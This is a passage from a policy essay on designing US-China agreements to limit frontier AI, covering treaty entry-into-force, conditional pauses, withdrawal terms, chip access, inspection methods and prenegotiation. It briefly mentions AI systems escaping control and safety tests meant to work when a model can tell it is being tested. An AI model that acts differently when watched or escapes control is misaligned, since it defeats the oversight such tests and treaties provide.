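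Compensation is harder to design for AI than it was for CFCs. An Indian family could have a refrigerator without CFCs, but a state that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute and may also lose military power. The sums are also much larger. Meta's planned spending on computing for 2026 is about 600 times the ozone fund's first three-year budget.

### When easier terms for one party lose another

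In 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed that the next climate treaty would limit emissions from industrial countries and add no new duties for developing ones, including China and India. The United States Senate responded on 25 July 1997, more than four months before negotiators in Kyoto finished the text. It voted 95 to 0 for a resolution from Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel against signing any treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in "the same compliance period". The senators also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

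The resolution had no legal force, but no senator had opposed it, and any treaty would need the Senate's approval. The Kyoto Protocol still set no emissions limits for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing its exemption of China and India.

The Senate rejected the agreement early and wrote out its conditions, but the negotiators still couldn't meet them. Developing countries had made their own exemption a condition of the talks, so a text that satisfied the Senate would have lost those countries' support.

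Giving countries different duties doesn't always have this effect. In March 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, even though it let poorer countries delay their cuts by ten years. After that they had to make the same cuts as everyone else, while the Kyoto exemption had no end date. Replacing CFCs also cost far less than replacing coal and oil, and American companies were well placed to sell the substitutes.

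The Byrd-Hagel resolution is a useful guide for AI terms because it called for commitments in the same period, not equal commitments. Under that test, China could have lighter duties than America if they began on the same day, but even identical duties would fail if China's began two years later. A drafter could, for example, have both countries start reporting incidents and testing new models on the same day, but give Chinese operators longer to register their smaller data centres. American critics already compare AI agreements with climate treaties that bound America first, so they will check the start dates.

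### Who must join before the limits begin

A government may accept limits in principle but fear being bound while its rival is not. An entry-into-force clause can remove that fear by delaying all obligations until named parties have ratified the treaty. However, any one of those parties can then block the treaty by refusing to ratify.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is the extreme case. It takes effect only when 44 listed states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Britain, China and Russia wanted a strict clause so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside, but the clause gave India a new reason to refuse. India objected that other states had no right to make its signature a condition, blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva and never signed. In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48. By the end of 2023 nine of the 44 ratifications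 were missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States, and Russia, which had just withdrawn its ratification. Nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and nearly all governments have stopped testing, but no one can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

A long list of states that must all ratify is risky even if each is likely to do so. If each of 44 states independently has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. With two states, it is 96 per cent.

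The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem. It required ratification by only 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so it took effect in January 1989 without India and China, and its members improved the offer to them afterwards. Rules based on shares can still create veto holders by accident. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrial world's 1990 emissions. After the United States, which accounted for more than a third of those emissions, withdrew, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

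A share of computing power would be a poor test for when an AI treaty takes effect. If China has a seventh as much computing power as the United States, the United States holds about 88 per cent of the two countries' total. The United States and its allies could then meet a two-thirds rule without China, and the treaty would begin as the exclusive bloc that Chinese officials object to. Requiring both the United States and China to join is simpler, and it gives a veto only to the two governments that could wreck the agreement anyway.

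Existing drafts of AI treaties contain little about entry into force. The fullest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. None of its 15 articles governs entry into force, although members have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to register and consolidate their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. An entry-into-force clause that names only the United States and China is therefore enough to start with, but the treaty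 also needs to give other countries a reason to join soon afterwards.

### Limits that wait for a danger sign

Some governments may refuse to slow down because they expect no danger for years. A drafter can offer them limits that take effect only when an agreed warning sign appears, such as evidence that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

In the invented example, suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that AI will turn out to be dangerous. In that case racing would carry a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, and otherwise none. Its overall estimate of the race risk is 5 per cent, and any freeze still carries the original 5 per cent risk. The rival compares three options:

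- Racing is worth 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 23.5.
- An immediate freeze with a share of 28 is worth 21.6, so it refuses.
- A freeze that starts only if the sign appears, with the original share of 20, is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 14 = 26.8, so it accepts.

The leader loses almost nothing by waiting for a sign of danger before freezing. If it thinks the danger is 80 per cent likely, which matches its 20 per cent estimate of the race risk, it expects 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 71 = 70.8, compared with 71 from freezing at once. This rival will accept a freeze that waits for a sign, though the extra 8 points could not persuade it to freeze at once.

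This assumes that the sign appears in time. If it fails to appear in half of the dangerous cases, the rival's payoff falls only to about 25.2, but the leader's falls to 53.4. Because an unreliable sign mainly hurts the party that believes in the danger, that party should insist on a better test, even though the other has little reason to care.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a treaty along these lines. The first version, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, built on a recommendation by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that commitments should take effect when a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives fuller terms. Any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation would have to pass audits by government safety institutes during development.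 If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

Pausing each model only when it becomes dangerous would suit a government that shares the view Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers, that no crisis is near. It would also avoid freezing the rival in second place, since a Chinese developer could continue until its own model reached the same point. But Trump's objection would still apply, because the leader would normally stop first and watch the rival catch up. Drafters could instead require every developer to stop when any one model becomes dangerous. That would protect the American lead but revive the Chinese complaint about a permanent second place.

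Rivals may also dispute how much computation should bring a model under the rules. Proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A fixed limit also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, so a model as capable as one that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations could be trained under a limit of 10²⁴ after about 15 months. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, which gives rivals another reason to object.

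Computation only determines which models to examine, and tests must then show whether a model is dangerous. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti has therefore suggested tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial with novices. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would require developers to show that a model is safe. That protects against missed dangers, but developers could reasonably object that no one yet knows how to prove this. Britain's safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

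The terms should also specify what happens when the institutes disagree, which Scholefield and colleagues leave open. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each recognise a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. If either can order a pause, they stop 96 per cent of dangerous models but also 19 per cent of safe ones. If both must agree, they stop 64 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones. The first rule lets Beijing halt an American model on a pretext, while the second lets each government block a pause to protect its own companies. A drafter could let either institute order a short pause but require both to agree to extend it.

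### How a party can leave

Governments accept limits more readily if they can withdraw from them, but that option makes the limits less useful to everyone else. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. Their exit terms mostly cover a party that wants to leave early, and a common clause lets it withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many states don't recognise that withdrawal.

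Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement based on a ceiling for computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave earlier, for extraordinary reasons, on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members would want to be free of the agreement before an outside country finished one.

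The MIRI draft has no end date, and a party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking tools. Other members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. It is hard to imagine 67 senators agreeing that a future president could leave only by giving up the world's largest stock of AI chips. The American and Chinese governments also run the agreement by consensus, so if one of them were leaving, it could block the arrangements for giving up its own chips and tools.

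Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the remaining members more time before the departing party can catch up. In Gan's model, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year freeze. If it complies until its notice expires, the leader has 12.6 months after the follower gives notice under Finke's rule and 20.6 under MIRI's. After a two-year freeze, the leader has 9.7 and 17.7 months. Notice does not protect against a party that cheats in secret, and detecting such cheating depends on inspection.

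A fixed term addresses a rival's fear of permanent second place, since the rival knows when it can race again. But it also gives the rival a date to prepare for. Finke concedes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months getting ready, and that either government could make it lapse by rejecting every proposed condition. A single member could likewise end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 for all members on two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934. In Gan's example, a full freeze stays stable for only about 19 months, far short of five years.

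Finke also rates possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A calendar date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better measure, but governments would argue over whether it had happened. A drafter could combine the two by setting a date on which the limits rise by a stated amount unless the parties agree to keep them, and moving that date earlier if safety results are verified. The rival would then have a guaranteed way out of second place, though the party that fears the danger more would bear the risk if safety research fell behind.

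### What the drafts offer on chips and shared benefits

The three AI designs give different answers to the most common Chinese objection, that America asks for cooperation while withholding chips.

| Draft | Objection it answers | Objection it invites | Chips | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Beijing is denied chips; either power could be outvoted | Washington gives up its lead; other states have no vote | Members may normally buy them, outsiders may not | Continued use of existing models and safe specialised AI, but no fund |
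| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | The danger is too far off to justify limits now | The leader stops first | Tracking and reporting of chips, but no promise of supply | Recommended as an incentive, with no clause to provide them |
| Five-year agreement (Finke) | The rival stays second for ever | A party can wait for the end and then race | None | None promised; a joint AI project is one possible condition for relaxing limits |

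The conditional treaty's supporters have described a better offer than its terms contain. An article in the South China Morning Post urged Trump and Xi to sign it, said that China must join the network of safety institutes, and envisaged replacing America's unilateral controls on computing with controls "on equal terms". Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, yet their list of provisions contains neither. A Chinese official who read only the list would see audits and reporting duties with nothing in return. One proposal they review would fill part of the gap by having members restrict trade in AI products with countries that fail to meet the standards. That would attract smaller countries more than China, which has a large market of its own.

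MIRI's draft goes furthest. AI chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Belfield's plan also makes access to chips the reward for joining, but MIRI's would give China a leading role from the start. China and the United States could each veto decisions, and any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, and DeepSeek used slightly more than that for a model it released in late 2024. Scher and colleagues admit that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead", which American opponents would raise first.

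The two vetoes would reassure Washington and Beijing but disadvantage everyone else. An alternative version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15 that can make most decisions by majority vote: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Other countries would find that fairer, but the Trump administration has resisted bodies in which it could be outvoted. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is another difficulty. The MIRI researchers suggest that it could accept the rules without becoming a party, as it does with nuclear inspections. A drafter should settle that wording carefully before Beijing sees the text.

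The chip terms are less generous to China than they look. Both powers would have to approve sales of chipmaking tools, so Washington could keep blocking them. The draft also lets the two governments cap the number of chips produced each year, and it restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into more efficient designs. Chinese manufacturers are behind in both manufacturing and design, and these rules would keep them there. Beijing would therefore get more access to imported chips, although it has turned away Nvidia's H200s, and less of the domestic chipmaking capacity it wants.

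Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can supply a country for much longer, and a member might build up its industry and then leave. A drafter could compromise with China by allowing its manufacturers to reach a stated level of technology, with each delivery of tools conditional on a period of compliance. American officials would still ask what would happen to the factories if China left. The exit clause would have to specify this, and the stricter its terms, the less the tools would be worth to Beijing.

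## Designing inspection that a rival will not treat as spying

A government that accepts limits on AI will want to check that its rival keeps to them too. But inspectors looking for a forbidden training run may also learn which companies work for the army, how a data centre is secured and how advanced a model is. A government may therefore refuse inspection even if it intends to comply, and without inspection its rival may refuse the whole agreement.

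### The least inspection one side needs and the most the other will bear

Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches for it. Inspection has to be good enough that cheating doesn't pay. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state wouldn't do better by breaking the deal and using what its inspectors had learned. If *n* is the least inspection that one side needs and *b* is the most that the other can bear, inspectors can make a deal work only if

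*n* ≤ *b*.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the two limits come from. Let *t* be the chance that inspection catches a secret weapons programme in a given period. The programme costs 1 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, which would be worth 60. Keeping the agreement is worth 10, and the cheat loses that if it gets caught or if it succeeds and reveals the weapon. It therefore complies if

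(0.1 + 0.9 × *t*) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 60 − 1,

which makes *n* about 44 per cent. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to the inspecting state, while breaking it and exploiting the inspectors' findings is worth 35 + 25*t*. Then *b* is 60 per cent, and any level of inspection between 44 and 60 per cent will do.

If the same sites also hold military secrets, exploiting the findings might be worth 35 + 50*t*. That lowers *b* to 30 per cent, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides. Faster cheating has a similar effect. If the secret programme has a 15 per cent chance of success per period, *n* rises to about 76 per cent.

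In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspection exposes nothing except cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. A deal is also possible without inspectors if satellites and spies can already detect enough. An appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

They tested the theory on three periods, using archives and earlier histories to learn what officials thought inspection would reveal. The first was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction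 as a sign of hidden weapons, which helped lead to the 2003 war. If a site holds other secrets, a drafter should be slow to treat a refusal of inspection as evidence of cheating.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could count ships that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspection, which Britain opposed, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite.

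These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, so we can't tell from them how often this problem prevents an agreement. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman also argues in a 2026 book that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

### Why Moscow refused in 1955 and agreed in 1986

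At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of all their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told him the offer, known as Open Skies, was an espionage plot.

The offer gave both sides the same rights, but American maps and newspapers already revealed much of what Soviet aircraft would have photographed, while the Americans knew little about Soviet bases. The Soviet bomber force was also weaker than American officials feared, and photographs would have shown this. The offer did not limit any weapons, so Soviet leaders would have given up their secrecy for very little. A year later the Americans began taking the photographs anyway, from U-2 spy planes.

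In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in a 35-nation agreement on military exercises in Europe. A state that suspected an undeclared exercise could have inspectors there within 36 hours. The host could not refuse, but it had to accept only three inspections a year. In December 1987 the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Utah.

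By then Moscow had less to lose from inspection and more to gain. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory for a quarter of a century, so inspectors had less left to discover. The treaty would also remove American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union within minutes. The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev concluded that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence more than military strength. Inspection might embarrass the generals but would hardly change the balance of power.

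The Americans had changed their terms too. In the early 1980s they demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until they realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms at their own factories. They then proposed access to a single missile plant, where a sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the risk acceptable. Drafters can avoid wasting years on an impossible demand by first asking whether their own government would admit the inspectors they want to send.

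Open Skies eventually became a treaty, signed in 1992. It limited how sharp the photographs could be and let every member buy copies. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### How chemical companies protected their secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for AI than missile treaties are, because its inspectors visit private companies. A factory that makes pesticides may also be able to make nerve agents, and its owners have trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

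In the late 1980s, negotiating governments learned what inspections would expose by running trials at working chemical plants with the companies' help. Mock inspectors tried to determine whether a plant was making what its owners had declared, while the staff looked for ways to protect their secrets. British officials held similar trials at military sites and concluded that a host could protect most secrets by controlling what inspectors saw.

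The convention calls this "managed access". If a member accuses another of cheating and inspectors arrive, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn the rest of a recipe. A host that blocks a view has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' doubts in another way. It could, for example, cover a control panel but let them take a sample from the pipe.

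Inspectors may also see only some of the buildings, chosen at random. If they enter five of a site's 20 buildings, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding a violation in one building and a 72 per cent chance of finding at least part of one that occupies four. Random access therefore works best against large violations, which is encouraging for AI because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

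Syria joined the convention in 2013, but inspectors later found that its declaration was incomplete and that it had used chemical weapons again. By 2024 no member had requested an inspection based on an accusation, so managed access has had no real test in the hardest cases. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

### What an AI inspector would check

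*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking an AI agreement into three tasks: making sure known chips follow the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. The table compares the main methods. Most of its readiness ratings follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 mechanisms.

| Check | What it shows | What it exposes | Who must trust the hardware | Readiness in 2026 |
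|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | The size of a country's computing power | Nobody for satellites; both sides for location checks inside chips | Satellites work now for large sites; registries and location checks need more engineering |
| Monitoring power use | Whether a site runs large machines around the clock | How busy the site is | Both sides must trust the meters | Works now for large loads, but can't reliably identify AI training |
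| Built-in hardware guarantees | How much computing a chip did, and of what kind | Only the agreed answers, unless someone has hidden a back door | Both sides, and they must also trust the designers and factories | Years of research away |
| Inspectors at sites | The chips, cables and seals that are present | Layout, security and anything else in view | Nobody for a count; both sides for instruments that examine computing | Possible now, but slow and labour-intensive |

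### Finding chips and data centres

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, though Huawei's suppliers in China would have to open their factories too.

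Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites of only 15 per cent, because it looked only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a fuller search could still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large coolers for its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government is hiding it.

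Whether this is good enough depends on the compute limit. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so about 80 hidden chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ within a year, and no satellite would find them. Scher and colleagues therefore want to monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path* sets a limit of 10²⁷. Reaching that in a year would take about 80,000 chips, and a government would struggle to hide that many.

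Electricity records can narrow the search, but they work best for large sites. A steady 10-megawatt load could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data centre. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use and other signals inside a data centre whose operator cooperates. Ansari found no systematic test against an operator trying to disguise the work.

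A location check can show whether a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and audits of cloud companies' capacity as relatively invasive. It recommends developing such checks for American export controls first, as a trial for wider agreements.

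That order could be a political mistake. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. A tool that becomes known for enforcing American controls may be hard to present later as a neutral inspection device, even if it reveals only a chip's location.

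### Hardware that both sides can trust

AI hardware could also monitor its own use. In one design, engineers seal a second processor into a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor records how the chip is used and erases its own secret keys if anyone opens the case. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model.

Each government would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest designing it jointly, with a written reason for every choice. If the governments can't work together that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

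Both sides would also need to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they test one device in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there are 100. Sampling can therefore protect against a large secret training run much better than against the theft of a model, which might require only one sabotaged device.

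The tools for inspection also take time to build. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own computing, and four more years before enough of them are in use. Monitoring devices outside the chip could be ready sooner. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues think engineers might design and install some within several months of focused work. These devices can use older chip technology, which a rival can examine or help to make, but nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

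Harack and colleagues would combine these devices with a data centre that both governments build and guard:

1. Monitoring devices at the developer's site record a short code that works like a fingerprint of the model and its training data but doesn't reveal them.
2. The developer sends the model and data in encrypted form to the shared data centre.
3. Computers there check them against the fingerprints, to make sure the developer hasn't substituted something else.
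4. The other government's tests run on the model. The developer need not know what they contain.
5. Only the results leave the building.

If this works, *n* can rise without lowering *b*, because better detection exposes nothing else. But the shared centre would handle both countries' most valuable models, and one successful break-in could reveal more than any visiting inspector could. Each side would also have to make sure the other could not use its own secret tests to smuggle data out with the results.

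### Inspectors and witnesses

Inspectors could start work without any new technology. They can count chips, check seals and confirm that a machine is switched off, but they can't see what a running chip is calculating. Without trusted instruments, they are therefore more useful for enforcing a shutdown than for enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development.

Managed access could make inspectors' visits more acceptable. A data-centre operator could cover customers' names and unrelated equipment, while inspectors could choose halls at random. Inspectors could also wait a few months before examining a training run, so that anything they learned would be less useful to a rival. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors would have fewer other secrets to see. Keeping the two apart is cheap when planning a new site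 but very expensive once the site is built.

People who work on AI can also reveal cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of checking: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and punished informers.

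A rival may accept several mild checks more easily than one intrusive check. If two independent methods each catch 30 per cent of violations, together they catch 51 per cent, more than the 44 per cent needed in the first example. But both methods have to cover the same kind of violation. Even three excellent methods of examining declared data centres won't detect cheating in an undeclared one.

### Would any of this satisfy Washington or Beijing?

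Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think limits on AI itself are unworkable. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need detailed access to tell them apart. Because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, that access would expose a great deal about both. Nuclear inspectors avoided this problem because a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

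Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or adding a technical mark, so that inspectors have less to search. But they describe the group as a cartel with stricter rules for outsiders, so unless China was a founding member, it would probably call the group an exclusive bloc.

Supporters of inspection concede much of the criticism. Harack and colleagues say that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, though they expect this to become possible after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware checks until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues admit that inspection under their draft could leak sensitive information. Supporters and critics still disagree about whether new tools can check a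 model without disclosing it. Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would probably have to see algorithms and training data. The shared data centre is meant to avoid this, but nobody has yet built one and let government hackers attack it, so neither side can settle the point.

The evaluators inside companies that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would solve a problem within the laboratory but not between rival states, as Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that checking can't be perfect and only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

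That is easier if the agreement is modest. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less. In the first example, halving the gain from cheating from 60 to 30 lowers *n* from 44 to 11 per cent. Both sides could then agree even if the sites held military secrets and *b* was only 30 per cent. But a modest agreement may be worth less to keep. If its value also falls from 10 to 5, *n* is 33 per cent, just above *b*, and the deal fails.

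Some agreements need little or no new inspection. Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify a project that pools their resources. An incident channel sets no limits for inspectors to check. Satellites and spies could probably verify a ceiling that applies only to the very largest clusters. A low ceiling on training, or a ban on certain research, would need most of the methods described here, including several that don't exist yet.

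A treaty that limits only what is easy to count leaves rivals free to compete in other ways. Under the battleship treaties, the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but kept competing in aircraft and land forces. A ceiling on large AI clusters could likewise push developers towards smaller sites and more efficient training methods, which are harder to inspect.

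## Choosing who proposes, where, and in what order

Getting governments to negotiate is often harder than reaching an agreement once they have started. Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who had worked on the Camp David peace talks between Egypt and Israel, made this argument in 1985. He was describing prenegotiation, the contacts in which parties decide whether to negotiate, about what and with whom. Saunders divided it into three stages:

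1. The parties define the problem.
2. Each commits itself to seeking a negotiated settlement.
3. They arrange the talks, including the agenda, the place and the delegates.

He thought that before leaders commit themselves, they ask whether the present situation still suits them, whether a fair settlement is conceivable, whether the other side could accept one, and whether the balance of power would let them get it.

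The political scientist Janice Gross Stein, who edited a set of case studies on prenegotiation in 1989, argued that this phase shapes the outcome because it settles who takes part and what they will discuss. A government also risks little by exploring a deal at this stage, since it can still walk away without breaking off formal talks. Each side can learn what the other fears even from contacts that don't lead to negotiations.

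Amodei's pacing essay skipped the first stage by proposing a solution before Chinese officials had accepted his definition of the problem. He defined it as the risk that AI might escape human control and the risk that China might overtake the democracies. Chinese officials could share the worry about control, but they have no reason to see China's progress as a problem.

### Private soundings or a public launch

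In a private sounding, the proposer asks the rival what it would refuse, before either side has taken a public position. The best recent precedent is the climate announcement that the United States and China made in 2014. Early that year President Obama wrote to Xi Jinping suggesting that they announce emissions targets together. Their officials negotiated in secret for months, and the two presidents announced the result in Beijing that November. The United States would cut its emissions by at least 26 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's would stop rising by around 2030. The announcement helped prepare the Paris climate agreement a year later.

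Secrecy caused political problems at home. Congress had taken no part, and Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. A proposer who consults a rival in private should therefore also consult the domestic groups that could later block an agreement.

The US-China dialogue on AI also began with quiet contacts. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open talks, and by July officials were planning a meeting for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Shortly before Xi's visit, Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in a New York bank's offices, where American officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, according to the defence website War on the Rocks (2026).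 That proposal survived, while the pacing essay drew public refusals within two days. But the essay's requests were also much larger, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy alone.

A public launch suits a proposer who needs allies more than the rival's immediate consent. Amodei's public launch won the support of three competing chief executives within days, which a private letter to Beijing could not have done. Private approaches can also leak, and an official can drop an unwelcome idea without anyone noticing.

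### Sharing the authorship

Two governments wrote the 2014 climate announcement together, so neither could easily call it the other's trap. Joint authorship should also weaken the tendency, found in the experiments on peace plans, to rate an offer lower because an adversary made it. However, two rivals writing together may include only what neither objects to, and other countries may resent a text they had no part in writing.

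A mediator can write the text instead. At Camp David in 1978, American officials drafted an agreement, asked the Egyptians and Israelis separately what was wrong with it, and rewrote it. They went through about 23 drafts in 13 days. Neither side had to concede anything until the end, because the mediators asked only for criticism until each leader had to say yes or no to the final draft. The negotiation scholar Roger Fisher recommended this method, which he called the one-text procedure. But the American mediators could also offer both countries aid, and few neutral drafters have anything comparable.

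Singapore has come closest to playing this part for AI. In May 2026 it hosted the meeting that led to the Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed on priorities for safety research, such as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues say that the report is not a policy document and that agreeing on such priorities puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. The list is therefore easy to endorse, and we can't infer from it whether the same people would accept limits. But the report also describes the dangers in terms that Chinese and American experts worked on together, which a drafter can use in Saunders's first stage.

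Who proposes an agreement also affects how it is received at home. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more forgiving of a conciliatory move towards an adversary when a hawkish president made it. A safety agreement with China may therefore be easier to defend in Washington if someone known for being tough on China proposes it.

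### Expert dialogues

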